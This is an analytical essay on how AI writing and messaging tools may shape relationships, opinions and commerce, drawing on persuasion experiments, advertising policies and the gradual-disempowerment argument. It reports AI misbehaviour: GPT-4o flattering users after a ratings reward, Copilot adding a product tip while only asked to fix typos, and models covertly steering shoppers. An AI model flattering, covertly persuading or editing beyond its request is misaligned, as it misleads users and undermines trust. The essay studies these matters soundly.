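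The chance for any single connection was below half of one per cent, but members typically had several hundred connections. Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that rely heavily on software, and the reverse was true in industries that rely on it less. This industry comparison covers only applications, because too little time had passed since 2019 to follow people into jobs.

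This is good causal evidence that changing contact suggestions can alter whom people know and where they later work. It is weaker evidence about how this happens, because the measure doesn't show whether the acquaintance recommended anyone or even mentioned the opening. Members in the second wave started 600,000 new jobs, but the suggestions did not create all of them, and a useful contact may sometimes only change which applicant gets an existing job. That could still be a real gain in access to work for someone without a well-connected family or university.

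### The dispute over consent

LinkedIn did not tell members it was running the tests, according to Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022). The company said it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, which allows it to use members' data for research, and had done the work "without any experimentation on members". LinkedIn had randomly assigned 20 million members to different algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with that last claim.

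Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre on data ethics at Marquette University, objected that some users seemed to have had better access to job opportunities than others. Rajkumar replied that "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job." His results suggest otherwise, at least while the tests ran, because members steered towards strong ties had a lower chance of getting a job through a new connection. The better defence is that LinkedIn didn't know in advance which version would help most, so if it had given everyone the same version, it might have chosen a worse one.

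Sinan Aral of MIT, another of the study's authors, argued that the company could learn from the experiment and then give everyone a better algorithm. LinkedIn applied the findings to other features, including a tool that alerts members when a contact is hiring, but it had not changed People You May Know as a result of the study when NZ Herald published the report. The journal had accepted the user agreement as sufficient, as in the dispute over Facebook's emotion experiment.

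### Whose messages come first

Email software has less power to introduce strangers, but it can affect which existing relationships a person keeps up. Gmail can return an unanswered email to the top of the inbox with a prompt to reply. If the landlord has forgotten about the tenant's boiler, a reminder helps them both. It could also help friends stay in touch during a busy month. But the software has to select which unanswered messages get a reminder.

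AI Inbox makes many more such choices. Google says it highlights tasks and lets "high-stakes items" rise to the top, such as a bill due tomorrow or a dentist's reminder. A long letter from an old friend has no deadline, so it may appear lower. AI Inbox also uses email frequency to pick out "VIPs", which could create a loop. Suppose two friends each send the landlord ten emails, and he answers eight from the friend whose messages appear at the top and five from the other. If the system counts those replies as evidence of who matters to him, its first guess will seem more accurate than it was. The friend who gets fewer replies may also start writing less.

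That loop is conjecture. Google's description doesn't establish that the system learns this way, and people have other ways to keep in touch. The system could even have the opposite effect if it ranked the landlord's sister highly because of what her emails say, even though he hardly ever answers them. Researchers could test this by turning the ranking on for a random half of a group of volunteers and comparing whom the two halves were writing to a year later, since a higher reply rate in the first week wouldn't settle the question.

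### Suggested replies and closeness

Experiments on suggested replies give firmer answers, though they cover minutes rather than years. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue for about seven minutes. Each person was randomly assigned, independently of their partner, to see Google's suggested replies or not. Participants could not tell whether a message from their partner was a suggestion.

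People whose partners used more suggestions rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. Hohenstein and colleagues showed that this effect was causal, using the same statistical method as the LinkedIn study. The estimate for cooperation is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from less than a fifth of the estimate to nearly double it. People also wrote more positively in their own words when their partners used suggestions, so the tone could spread beyond the messages that the AI supplied.

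By contrast, the more people *thought* their partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative they considered the partner and the less close they felt. This is only a correlation, and someone who found a partner cold or evasive might have blamed the AI. People's guesses were only weakly related to actual use (*r* = 0.22).

Labelling a message as AI-assisted lets recipients know that AI was used, but it may also make the message less valuable. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) finds that people treat a message with this label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. This makes sense for an apology, which is supposed to show that the sender cares enough to write one. A company that wants its users to seem warm therefore has a reason to leave the label off.

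An operator can also choose the tone of the suggestions. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues gave some people negative suggestions, and their conversations were more negative than those of people given positive suggestions or Google's usual ones. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. When the researchers excluded accepted suggestions from the analysis, the differences almost disappeared, so the tone in this experiment came mainly from those messages.

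The effect on a marriage or friendship is less clear. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said AI help had little or no effect on their relationships. Most wanted to keep using it anyway, partly because it made them less harsh or stopped things from getting worse. Several said it had helped them see conflicts with parents or partners differently. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), one user felt closer to the other person after sending a better reply, while another "barely thought about the counterpart" because choosing from a list of options was enough. These accounts are people's own impressions and cannot show what would have happened without AI.

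AI suggestions can help people who want to be kind but don't know what to say. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which such suggestions led people to express more empathy towards someone seeking emotional support. Those who had found it hardest to respond with empathy gained the most.

AI can also join a conversation under its own name or a persona, and people may then talk to it instead of to each other. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on online discussions in which 63% of people who posted got no reply when only humans took part. With generic AI participants, 27% got no reply, but people replied to one another less (0.35 replies per person, compared with 0.48 without AI). When the AI participants had distinct personas, 21% got no reply, and people replied to one another about as often as they did without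 AI.

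## How strong is the case that AI intermediaries cannot steer people much?

A sceptic can accept nearly every result described so far and still think the worry is overblown. AI tools may change texts, and biased ones may shift opinions in a six-minute experiment, but shifting the opinions of millions of people in one direction, and making the change last, is much harder. Political campaigns spend heavily on trying to do this, and field experiments suggest that they usually have very little effect.

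### Persuasion is hard, and it fades

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on how contact from American campaigns affects people's choice of candidate, and found an average effect of zero in general elections. Nine new experiments in the same paper, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, also had an average effect of zero.

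Online advertising looks just as weak. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. In samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, they found no detectable effect on what people knew, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted.

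That experiment removed both parties' ads, so it can't show what a one-sided campaign would have done. Most of the ads also went to a party's own supporters, whose support could not rise much. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, the results are consistent with a gain of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of extra spending by one party, against an estimated six votes for television ads. An effect too small to detect can therefore be worth buying if the price is low enough, and adding a line to a system prompt costs almost nothing.

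Kalla and Broockman also found two exceptions to their estimate of zero effect. One was when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters it could persuade. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), Working America ran early experiments to find such voters, and in one state it gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by targeting with polls and intuition. An operator that can test different wordings on millions of users could presumably find persuadable people at much lower cost. The other exception was contact long before election day, which persuaded voters at first, but the effect wore off.

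Chatbots that argue with people have much larger immediate effects, but these fade too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, most of which were instructed to persuade them. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

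In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters, and questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give far more to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

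Fading is less reassuring when people use a tool every day. Suppose an edited message moves a reader's opinion by one point, and 40% of any shift survives each month. If she receives one equally effective message a month, the total shift levels off at about 1.7 points (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 and so on). Repetition would sustain the effect but not increase it indefinitely. Nobody knows whether real opinions behave this way, and the 2026 paper leaves the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

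### An edited email is not an argument with a chatbot

The chatbots in these experiments were trying to change people's minds, and they succeeded mainly by writing a lot. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A tool that polishes the tenant's email about her boiler can't persuade through volume in this way, because the email has no room for that many claims.

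An intermediary's influence is also limited to the difference it makes to a message somebody would have sent anyway. Röttger and colleagues put this difference at 1.41 points for political paragraphs, towards whatever position the paragraph took. Because paragraphs take different positions, part of this small effect pushes readers in opposite directions. The effect was measured right after people read the paragraph, so it isn't clear how much of it lasts.

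Sceptics can also point out that a determined operator might gain less than people fear. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.43 points on average. This isn't settled, since *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies varied less.

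The experimental setting may also limit how far these results apply. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and according to both papers, probably not many people would sit through such discussions unpaid. Participants in 2025 did stay for seven turns on average, though they needed only two to earn the fee. But this problem hardly arises when an AI edits a message, because a landlord, for example, has to read his tenant's email anyway.

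Messages may also be more persuasive in real correspondence than in a survey. The people in these experiments were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Opinion scores also don't reliably predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, and that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The difference between surveys and ordinary life is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but it doesn't show that the true effects are smaller.

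### What LinkedIn's button shows about demand

Users decide whether to open a writing tool, what to ask it for and whether to keep the result. They might also not want the tool at all. In June 2025 LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said of its AI suggestions for polishing posts, "It's not as popular as I thought it would be, quite frankly." He said people are careful on LinkedIn because "this is your resume online", and that they risk a backlash if a post is too obviously AI-written (Ha, 2025, *LinkedIn CEO says AI writing assistant is not as popular as expected*).

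On 30 July 2026 LinkedIn announced it was withdrawing the tool. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a proofreading feature would replace it. Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* adds that the company was removing the version for private messages too. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's product chief, said the replacement "does not change your voice". At the same time, LinkedIn gave members a button to report posts that seemed like AI slop, and they clicked it more than a million times in two weeks.

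LinkedIn offered to rewrite members' posts, but few accepted and it gave up. This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because members who ignored the button may have used AI elsewhere. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, cites an analysis by Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, that flagged more than 40% of LinkedIn's long posts as entirely AI-generated. The detector can be wrong, and some of those posts probably came from automated accounts. But if the figure is even roughly right, many members were getting their text from other tools, whose operators had more say over the wording than LinkedIn did.

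LinkedIn also presented the withdrawal as part of its campaign against slop, not as a response to low demand. Srinivasan said in the same announcement that "many people refine thoughts with AI", according to Tubefilter (2026). LinkedIn promised new writing tools "in the near future" on a support page quoted in Thurrott's *LinkedIn Now Lets Users Report Suspected “AI Slop”*.

The complaints were about posts that sounded fake, not posts whose stance had changed, so an operator could fix the style and leave the bias in place. Even proofreading may not be entirely safe, because Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that models change a text's meaning when told to correct only its grammar. Being able to reject a draft protects only people who do so, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' own study seldom did.

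### Most messages are about nothing controversial

The share of messages that touch on a contested issue is surely small, which limits how far an AI intermediary can shift public opinion through ordinary correspondence. People write to each other about lunch, invoices and who is collecting the children, and a model that leans against the death penalty cannot express that view in a message about parking. There seems to be no published measurement of how many messages do touch on contested issues.

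The limit on steering is looser when the writer has a large audience. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that writers already use AI for speeches in national legislatures and articles in major news outlets. A biased edit to one such speech or article could reach more people than thousands of biased emails.

Routine messages can matter even when they have nothing to do with politics. If an AI drops the deadline from a tenant's email about her broken heating, she may spend another week without heat. The fact that most messages are routine is therefore quite a strong argument against the fear of mass political persuasion, but a much weaker one against the fear that AI will alter how people treat each other.

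### Do rival influences cancel out?

People hear from friends who use different AI tools or none, and from newspapers, relatives and campaigns. If one company's model leans left and another's leans right, someone who reads messages edited by both may end up with the same views she started with, because the two slants cancel out. The same effect would help explain why campaigns achieve so little in general elections, when both sides are trying to persuade the same voters.

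But biases cancel out only if models lean in opposite directions, and the nine that Tsirtsis and colleagues audited mostly lean the same way, even though they came from five families. The researchers suggest this may be because the models learned from largely the same internet data. If so, competition between companies wouldn't remove the bias.

This is a good reply, but it rests on a narrow sample. Eight of the nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Most people who use the tools in Gmail or ChatGPT rely on proprietary models, and an audit of a single proprietary model can't show that the rest share its lean.

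The three leading assistants in Röttger and colleagues' study changed readers' impressions in the same direction and by almost the same amount. On politics, though, they all tended to make writers seem more extreme, which could cancel out in the average. The argument that effects cancel out fails on the few topics where models lean the same way, but it may well hold on many others.

Equal access to AI wouldn't guarantee an equal contest either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute depend on the same few models, the companies that build them gain leverage because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If a model refuses to argue a campaign's case, or argues it weakly, that campaign can't offset the other side's persuasion.

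### Would exposure cost an operator its users?

A company caught biasing private messages would face furious users, bad press and probably an investigation. That risk deters a firm whose business depends on people trusting it with their email. LinkedIn's retreat shows that a platform can change course even when its members are merely irritated.

Past scandals suggest that users complain about a platform sooner than they leave it. Facebook's emotion experiment became public in 2014 and caused an outcry over consent, yet 231 million people in the United States used the site each month in late 2020. A week-long experiment on emotional words is much milder than a secret political campaign, so this doesn't show that Facebook would have survived the discovery of such a campaign.

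The threat of exposure also works only if someone can expose the bias, which is hard in private messages. And it deters only deliberate steering, whereas a company may not know about a bias that comes from training data. The company may lose users if it fixes the bias, since people liked the assistant less after Röttger and colleagues reduced how much it distorted their stance.

### A rough calculation

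The table multiplies the sceptics' main doubts together to illustrate their combined effect. It is not a forecast. It assumes a person who reads 1,000 personal messages in a year, from people who write equally often whether or not they use AI.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of senders who let AI rewrite their messages | 10% | 50% |
| Share of messages on contested matters | 1% | 5% |
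| Shift in the reader's opinion per edited message, towards one common side | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 5% | 40% |
| **Total lasting shift after 1,000 messages** | **0.005 points** | **5 points** |

The first two rows are guesses. The third row's high figure is about one-third of the 1.41 points that Röttger and colleagues measured, because only part of that effect would push people towards the same side. The 5% is the share of the human persuaders' effect that remained after five to ten months in the 2026 follow-up, although this could have been due to chance. The 40% is roughly the share of a chatbot's effect that remained after one month, which is generous because most of a year's messages are more than a month old.

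The totals combine all topics. If the contested messages were spread evenly over ten topics, the lasting shift on each would be 0.0005 points in the low case and 0.5 in the high case. Suppose opinions on a topic follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, centred on the line between the two sides. The low case would then move about eight people in every million across the line, and the high case about eight in every thousand.

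No single assumption differs by more than a factor of eight between the columns, but the totals differ by a factor of a thousand. Someone who finds the low column plausible can reasonably stop worrying about AI intermediaries' effect on public opinion. In the high column, hardly anyone's views change noticeably, but the result of a very close referendum could change.

The calculation leaves out any change in the writers' own views and the possibility that a social network amplifies or damps the shift. It also treats the topics as equally common, though most contested messages in the weeks before a referendum might concern a single question. If all of them did for the whole year, the shift on that question would be the full 5 points in the high case. That assumes the twenty-fifth edited message on a subject moves a reader as much as the first, which is unlikely.

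## What would a company gain by steering messages?

A company that runs an AI intermediary can profit by selling advertising, getting people to use the intermediary more, or collecting data that improves its products. Each could give the company a reason to influence what people write and read. Advertising is the most obvious reason because a third party pays for the influence, and companies have long used private text to choose which ads to show.

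### Ads chosen from private text

Google paid for Gmail in its early years partly with ads based on the contents of people's emails. The Independent reports that lawmakers and consumer groups objected, but Gmail kept growing and rivals adopted similar features. In June 2017, 13 years after Gmail's launch, Google announced that it would stop using the contents of personal accounts to choose ads. In January 2026, it launched AI features that analyse inbox content, and it promises not to train Gemini on that content.

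Google read emails to choose which ads to show beside them. The ads never changed the emails, so the practice raises a question of privacy rather than steering. But it gave Google a reason to have software read everyone's mail, and public anger took a long time to end it.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who chats with the AI about hiking, for example, might then see ads for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, politics, health or several other sensitive topics to show ads. According to MacRumors (2025), users could opt out only by not using the AI, and the change did not at first apply in the EU or the UK.

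The new policy applies to chats with the AI, not to messages between people. PolitiFact checked a viral claim about the policy and found that Meta doesn't train its AI on private messages in Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger. The distinction is less clear when people use the AI to handle their messages. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages the user has shared. If the landlord pastes the tenant's message into Meta AI and asks how to answer it, Meta may record the message even if the tenant has never used the AI, though it wouldn't necessarily use it to choose her ads.

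ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, to adults on the free tier and the cheap Go subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers learn how many people viewed or clicked an ad, but they don't see the chats. OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. So if the tenant used the free version to polish her email about the boiler, an ad for a heating engineer might appear below the result, but the email should contain no advertising.

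ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October 2026, reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. The ad labels have also become easier to miss. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label at the top to no box and a small label at the side. OpenAI told AdExchanger that its ads remain distinct from ChatGPT's responses.

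### From the ad slot into the message

Companies have already sold placement inside private conversations, though not in AI drafts. People use Tenor to search for GIFs (short looping clips) and paste them into messages. Digital Trends reported that Starbucks could pay to have its branded clips appear first in searches for "good morning", and would pay only when someone shared one. When Google agreed to buy Tenor in 2018, about 300 million people used it each month and advertisers were paying up to $500,000 for sponsored clips, according to Marketing Dive. The recipient got an advertisement as a greeting from a friend, though the sender could at least see the brand and pick another clip.

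A writing tool could do the same with words. If someone types "Let's meet for", the tool might normally suggest "coffee", but a café chain could pay to have its name suggested instead. The operator could hold an auction and put the winner's name in the system prompt, or insert the name after the model has written the text. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes research on auctions for advertising in AI output, and a system called PILA that adds sponsored content by rewriting a finished answer, without changing the underlying model. PILA was built for chatbot answers, but the same method would presumably work on an email.

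In March 2026 something that looked much like this happened on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing and reviewing code. Programmers there propose changes in "pull requests", which include a description for their colleagues to read. Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, found that when a colleague asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot to correct typos in a pull request, it also added a tip recommending Raycast, another company's productivity tool, with a link (heise online quotes the text). TechSpot (2026) reports that a search then found more than 11,000 pull requests with nearly identical messages. Manson said he hadn't known that Copilot could edit other users' descriptions.

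Apparently nobody had paid for the tip. According to Windows Latest (2026), Raycast denied having an advertising deal, and GitHub blamed a programming error. GitHub had intended such tips only for pull requests that Copilot created itself, which probably make up some of the 11,000. It removed all the tips. The public has only the companies' word for this explanation. Even if it is accurate, an assistant that was supposed to fix typos put a product recommendation into text that a person had written for others to read.

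There is no public evidence that any company has taken payment to change the drafts people send each other, though doing so might be profitable. Tenor sold places in a list of ready-made clips, and the Copilot tips seem to have earned nothing. The lack of evidence is less reassuring because outsiders cannot audit private drafts.

### Would people notice?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested how well shoppers spot paid influence. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, a fifth of which were randomly treated as sponsored. One group used a search page with sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five leading models. In some chats, the model listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. In the rest, it was told to persuade people to choose them. Some of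 the persuasive chats came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, while in others the model was told to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

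To calculate the detection score, we take the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, and average it over all participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Choosing at random would give a score of about 20%.

The chat format made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade mattered, and the warning and labels reduced its effect by an amount that could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, so an operator that wanted to avoid detection would have to give up some sales.

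The models also did much of their steering by talking down the alternatives. They added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly, and both tactics predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics. Labelling the sponsored item doesn't address how the model describes the others. If the landlord gets two quotes for a new boiler and reads only a summary of the emails, a model could favour one firm by describing the other in half a dull sentence, without writing anything false or promotional.

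The book experiment probably overstates how much an operator could steer a draft. Participants had little at stake and often no strong preference, but the tenant knows what she wants from her landlord and would be puzzled to find a brand name in her email. Still, *LLMAdBench* cites a 2025 study in which people often didn't recognise personalised ads in chatbot answers, and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads.

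Shoppers have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an audit in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to. It then tested short requests that a user could add, such as asking for a table. The best request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two of OpenAI's. This works because a shopper knows there are other flights to compare, whereas someone who asks for a politer email has no obvious list of alternatives to request.

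### When approval is the reward

Users' clicks, acceptances and ratings can steer a model, just as paid raters' preference for apologies can. If users accept "whenever you get a chance" more often than "by Friday, please", a model trained on acceptances will favour the first phrase, and the feature will look more popular to the company. A tenant who uses that phrase to request a boiler repair may wait longer for it, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure the delay.

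OpenAI had a public failure of this kind after it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users were soon sharing examples of the model flattering them and praising obviously bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests on a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

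People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter, even though nobody seems to have wanted that. Such a model might tell a tenant that her angriest draft to her landlord was perfectly fair, and tell the landlord the same about his reply. Both would be pleased with the tool and more annoyed with each other.

The episode is evidence that rewarding approval can produce behaviour its developer didn't intend, but not that OpenAI was trying to keep people talking for longer. Advertising gives a company more reason to try, because a longer conversation leaves more room for ads and reveals more about what the user might buy. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reports an expert's prediction, made before the policy took effect, that Meta's next step would be to design bots that keep people talking.

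For email, the incentive is less clear. Most people want to finish their correspondence, so a tool that settles the boiler problem in one message may be worth more to them than one that drags it out over six. A company that measures its success by the number of messages written with its tool would gain from the longer exchange, while one that charges a monthly fee would do better with the shorter one, as long as the tenant realises the tool saved her time.

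### What drafts give away

When a tenant uses an AI tool to soften an email to her landlord, the landlord sees only the polite version. The company that runs the tool may also have her original draft ("Fix it by Friday or I'm taking it off the rent"), her request to soften it and any words she put back afterwards. Together, these records reveal more about the relationship than most other kinds of data, because they show what she wanted to say, what she decided not to say and how she thinks she ought to sound to a landlord.

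Corrections are also useful for training. If many users delete "I hope this email finds you well", the developer learns to stop suggesting it without paying anyone to rate examples. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that established platforms can use feedback and records of people's work to build better AI agents than newcomers can. An agent that has learned about someone for years would also be hard to leave, because a rival would have to learn it all again. They say such agents would know users "like a close friend" while favouring the platform's own products or those of vendors that pay it. This is an argument about where the incentives lead, not a report of what existing agents do.

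A company that wants data has a reason to turn its tools on by default, put them in front of as many messages as possible and keep competitors out, as Meta did when it barred rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp. Wanting data does not by itself give the company a reason to favour any particular wording. It may even be a reason not to steer, because corrections are most useful when they reflect what people really want. If a model keeps pushing everyone towards one phrase and they accept it out of habit, the developer mostly learns about its own model.

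Not every company collects this data. If Apple's safeguards against storing users' data work as described, the company forgoes much of what it could learn from their drafts. Google's promise about Gmail covers the content of inboxes, but it may still let Google learn from how often people accept suggestions, since a count of acceptances needn't include any of that content.

### What the company could lose

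Advertising still earns OpenAI very little per person. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is less than $1 per user a year. The Go subscription costs $8 a month, or $96 a year, so if one Go subscriber left in disgust, OpenAI would lose as much revenue as it earns from showing ads to about a hundred average users. The average includes many people who see no ads, and revenue per user is likely to rise.

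Most users, however, don't have a subscription to cancel. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites an estimate from early 2025 that about 5% paid, and advertising can earn money from the rest. The article also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people which product to buy. OpenAI has since started selling ads but has promised to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers. The company could change its mind about that too, although breaking an explicit promise would hurt it more than dropping its earlier reluctance.

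Business customers are a stronger restraint. OpenAI shows no ads on its business and enterprise plans, and a law firm is unlikely to pay for a tool that inserts a rival's name into its letters. GitHub's executives began undoing the Copilot tips within hours of the developers' protests, according to TechSpot.

Ordinary users dislike the idea as well. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 64.6% called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. People may object less in practice. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, then told them which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. Among participants who had persuasive chats, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points. It barely changed in the search group, so people seemed to mind influence from a chatbot more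 than influence from search.

The law also makes secret advertising risky. The US Federal Trade Commission can already act against ads that mislead people about being ads, and a paid phrase hidden in a private email would be an obvious target. It would deceive the recipient as well, who would take it for the sender's own recommendation. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, therefore goes too far in writing that companies face no clear restrictions on how they interfere with people's mental autonomy, but is largely right that chatbots have no duty of loyalty to their users.

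Sponsorship disclosure rules are much less useful when nobody has paid to influence the messages. If a model makes everyone's complaints a little meeker because users approve of meek drafts, there is no sponsor to disclose.

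## What if the AI has aims its operator did not choose?

Lawsuits and angry customers can restrain a company that chooses to steer people's messages or profits from doing so. They are less useful if nobody chose to steer them, which two arguments suggest could happen. In the first, gradual disempowerment, people can lose influence without anyone intending it, because AI replaces them in one role after another even if every system does what its operator asked. The second considers what a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could do while carrying people's conversations. Evidence for either argument does little to support the other.

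### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. If AI could do all of this, the systems could keep running while people's wishes counted for less and less. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible and might even lead to human extinction.

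For culture, the mechanism resembles natural selection. Ideas, habits and values compete for people's attention, and those that help people, such as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes, tend to spread. Harmful ones spread too, but only up to a point, because a belief that ruins the communities holding it usually disappears with them. Kulveit and colleagues admit this is a poor safeguard, since ideologies have led people to commit genocide.

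That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of the culture. An idea could then spread because AI systems process it easily, whether or not it benefits people. AI could also produce and test new variants much faster than societies learn to resist the bad ones, as they slowly learned to do with spam.

The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now fall into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows a pattern passing from one model to another through public text. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so it's a weak example of culture that no longer depends on them.

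AI intermediaries already take over small parts of the work of culture, such as finding a phrase or deciding which point in a long thread matters. If their summaries keep requests and drop jokes and stories, people who want an answer may learn to write only requests. Intermediaries could also carry the communication people would need to notice that they were losing influence and do something about it.

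So far, people mostly share the work with the tools. The tenant still decides whether to complain about her boiler, and her landlord still decides whether to fix it. Generic AI participants come closer to replacing people when their presence leads people to reply less to one another. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely read content people still write themselves. Pangram's estimate of AI-written posts on LinkedIn is a rough measure of this, but it doesn't show whether members had lost any say over what their posts argued.

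### Do models prefer text written by models?

If AI systems sort what people read, their preferences could affect what people write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. They collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models each wrote their own version of every text. The same models then had to recommend one of two products, papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. Both texts described the same item, so only the writing differed.

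A preference for the model's text might just mean that the text was better. As a check, 13 research assistants also chose between the texts in each pair, without knowing who had written what. They judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Text by | Item | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
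| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is large for products and modest for most of the rest. The figures for people are rough because only six people judged each kind of item. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, adds that the texts carried no labels, so the models may not have been recognising AI authorship. Laurito and colleagues similarly suggest that the style of AI prose may make a model favour whatever the prose describes.

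Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that, in a typical run for which he had the records, the order of the two texts alone decided the choice on about 40% of items. Showing each pair in both orders stops this from favouring either author, but it pulls the measured preference towards 50%, so the real preference may be stronger.

Żatuchin mainly wanted to know whether each model preferred its *own* writing. He compared how often models chose their own text and other models' text, adjusting for how appealing each model's text was and how often each model chose AI text in general. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could be due to chance. A difference of five points would almost certainly have shown up, but the data can't rule out a smaller one.

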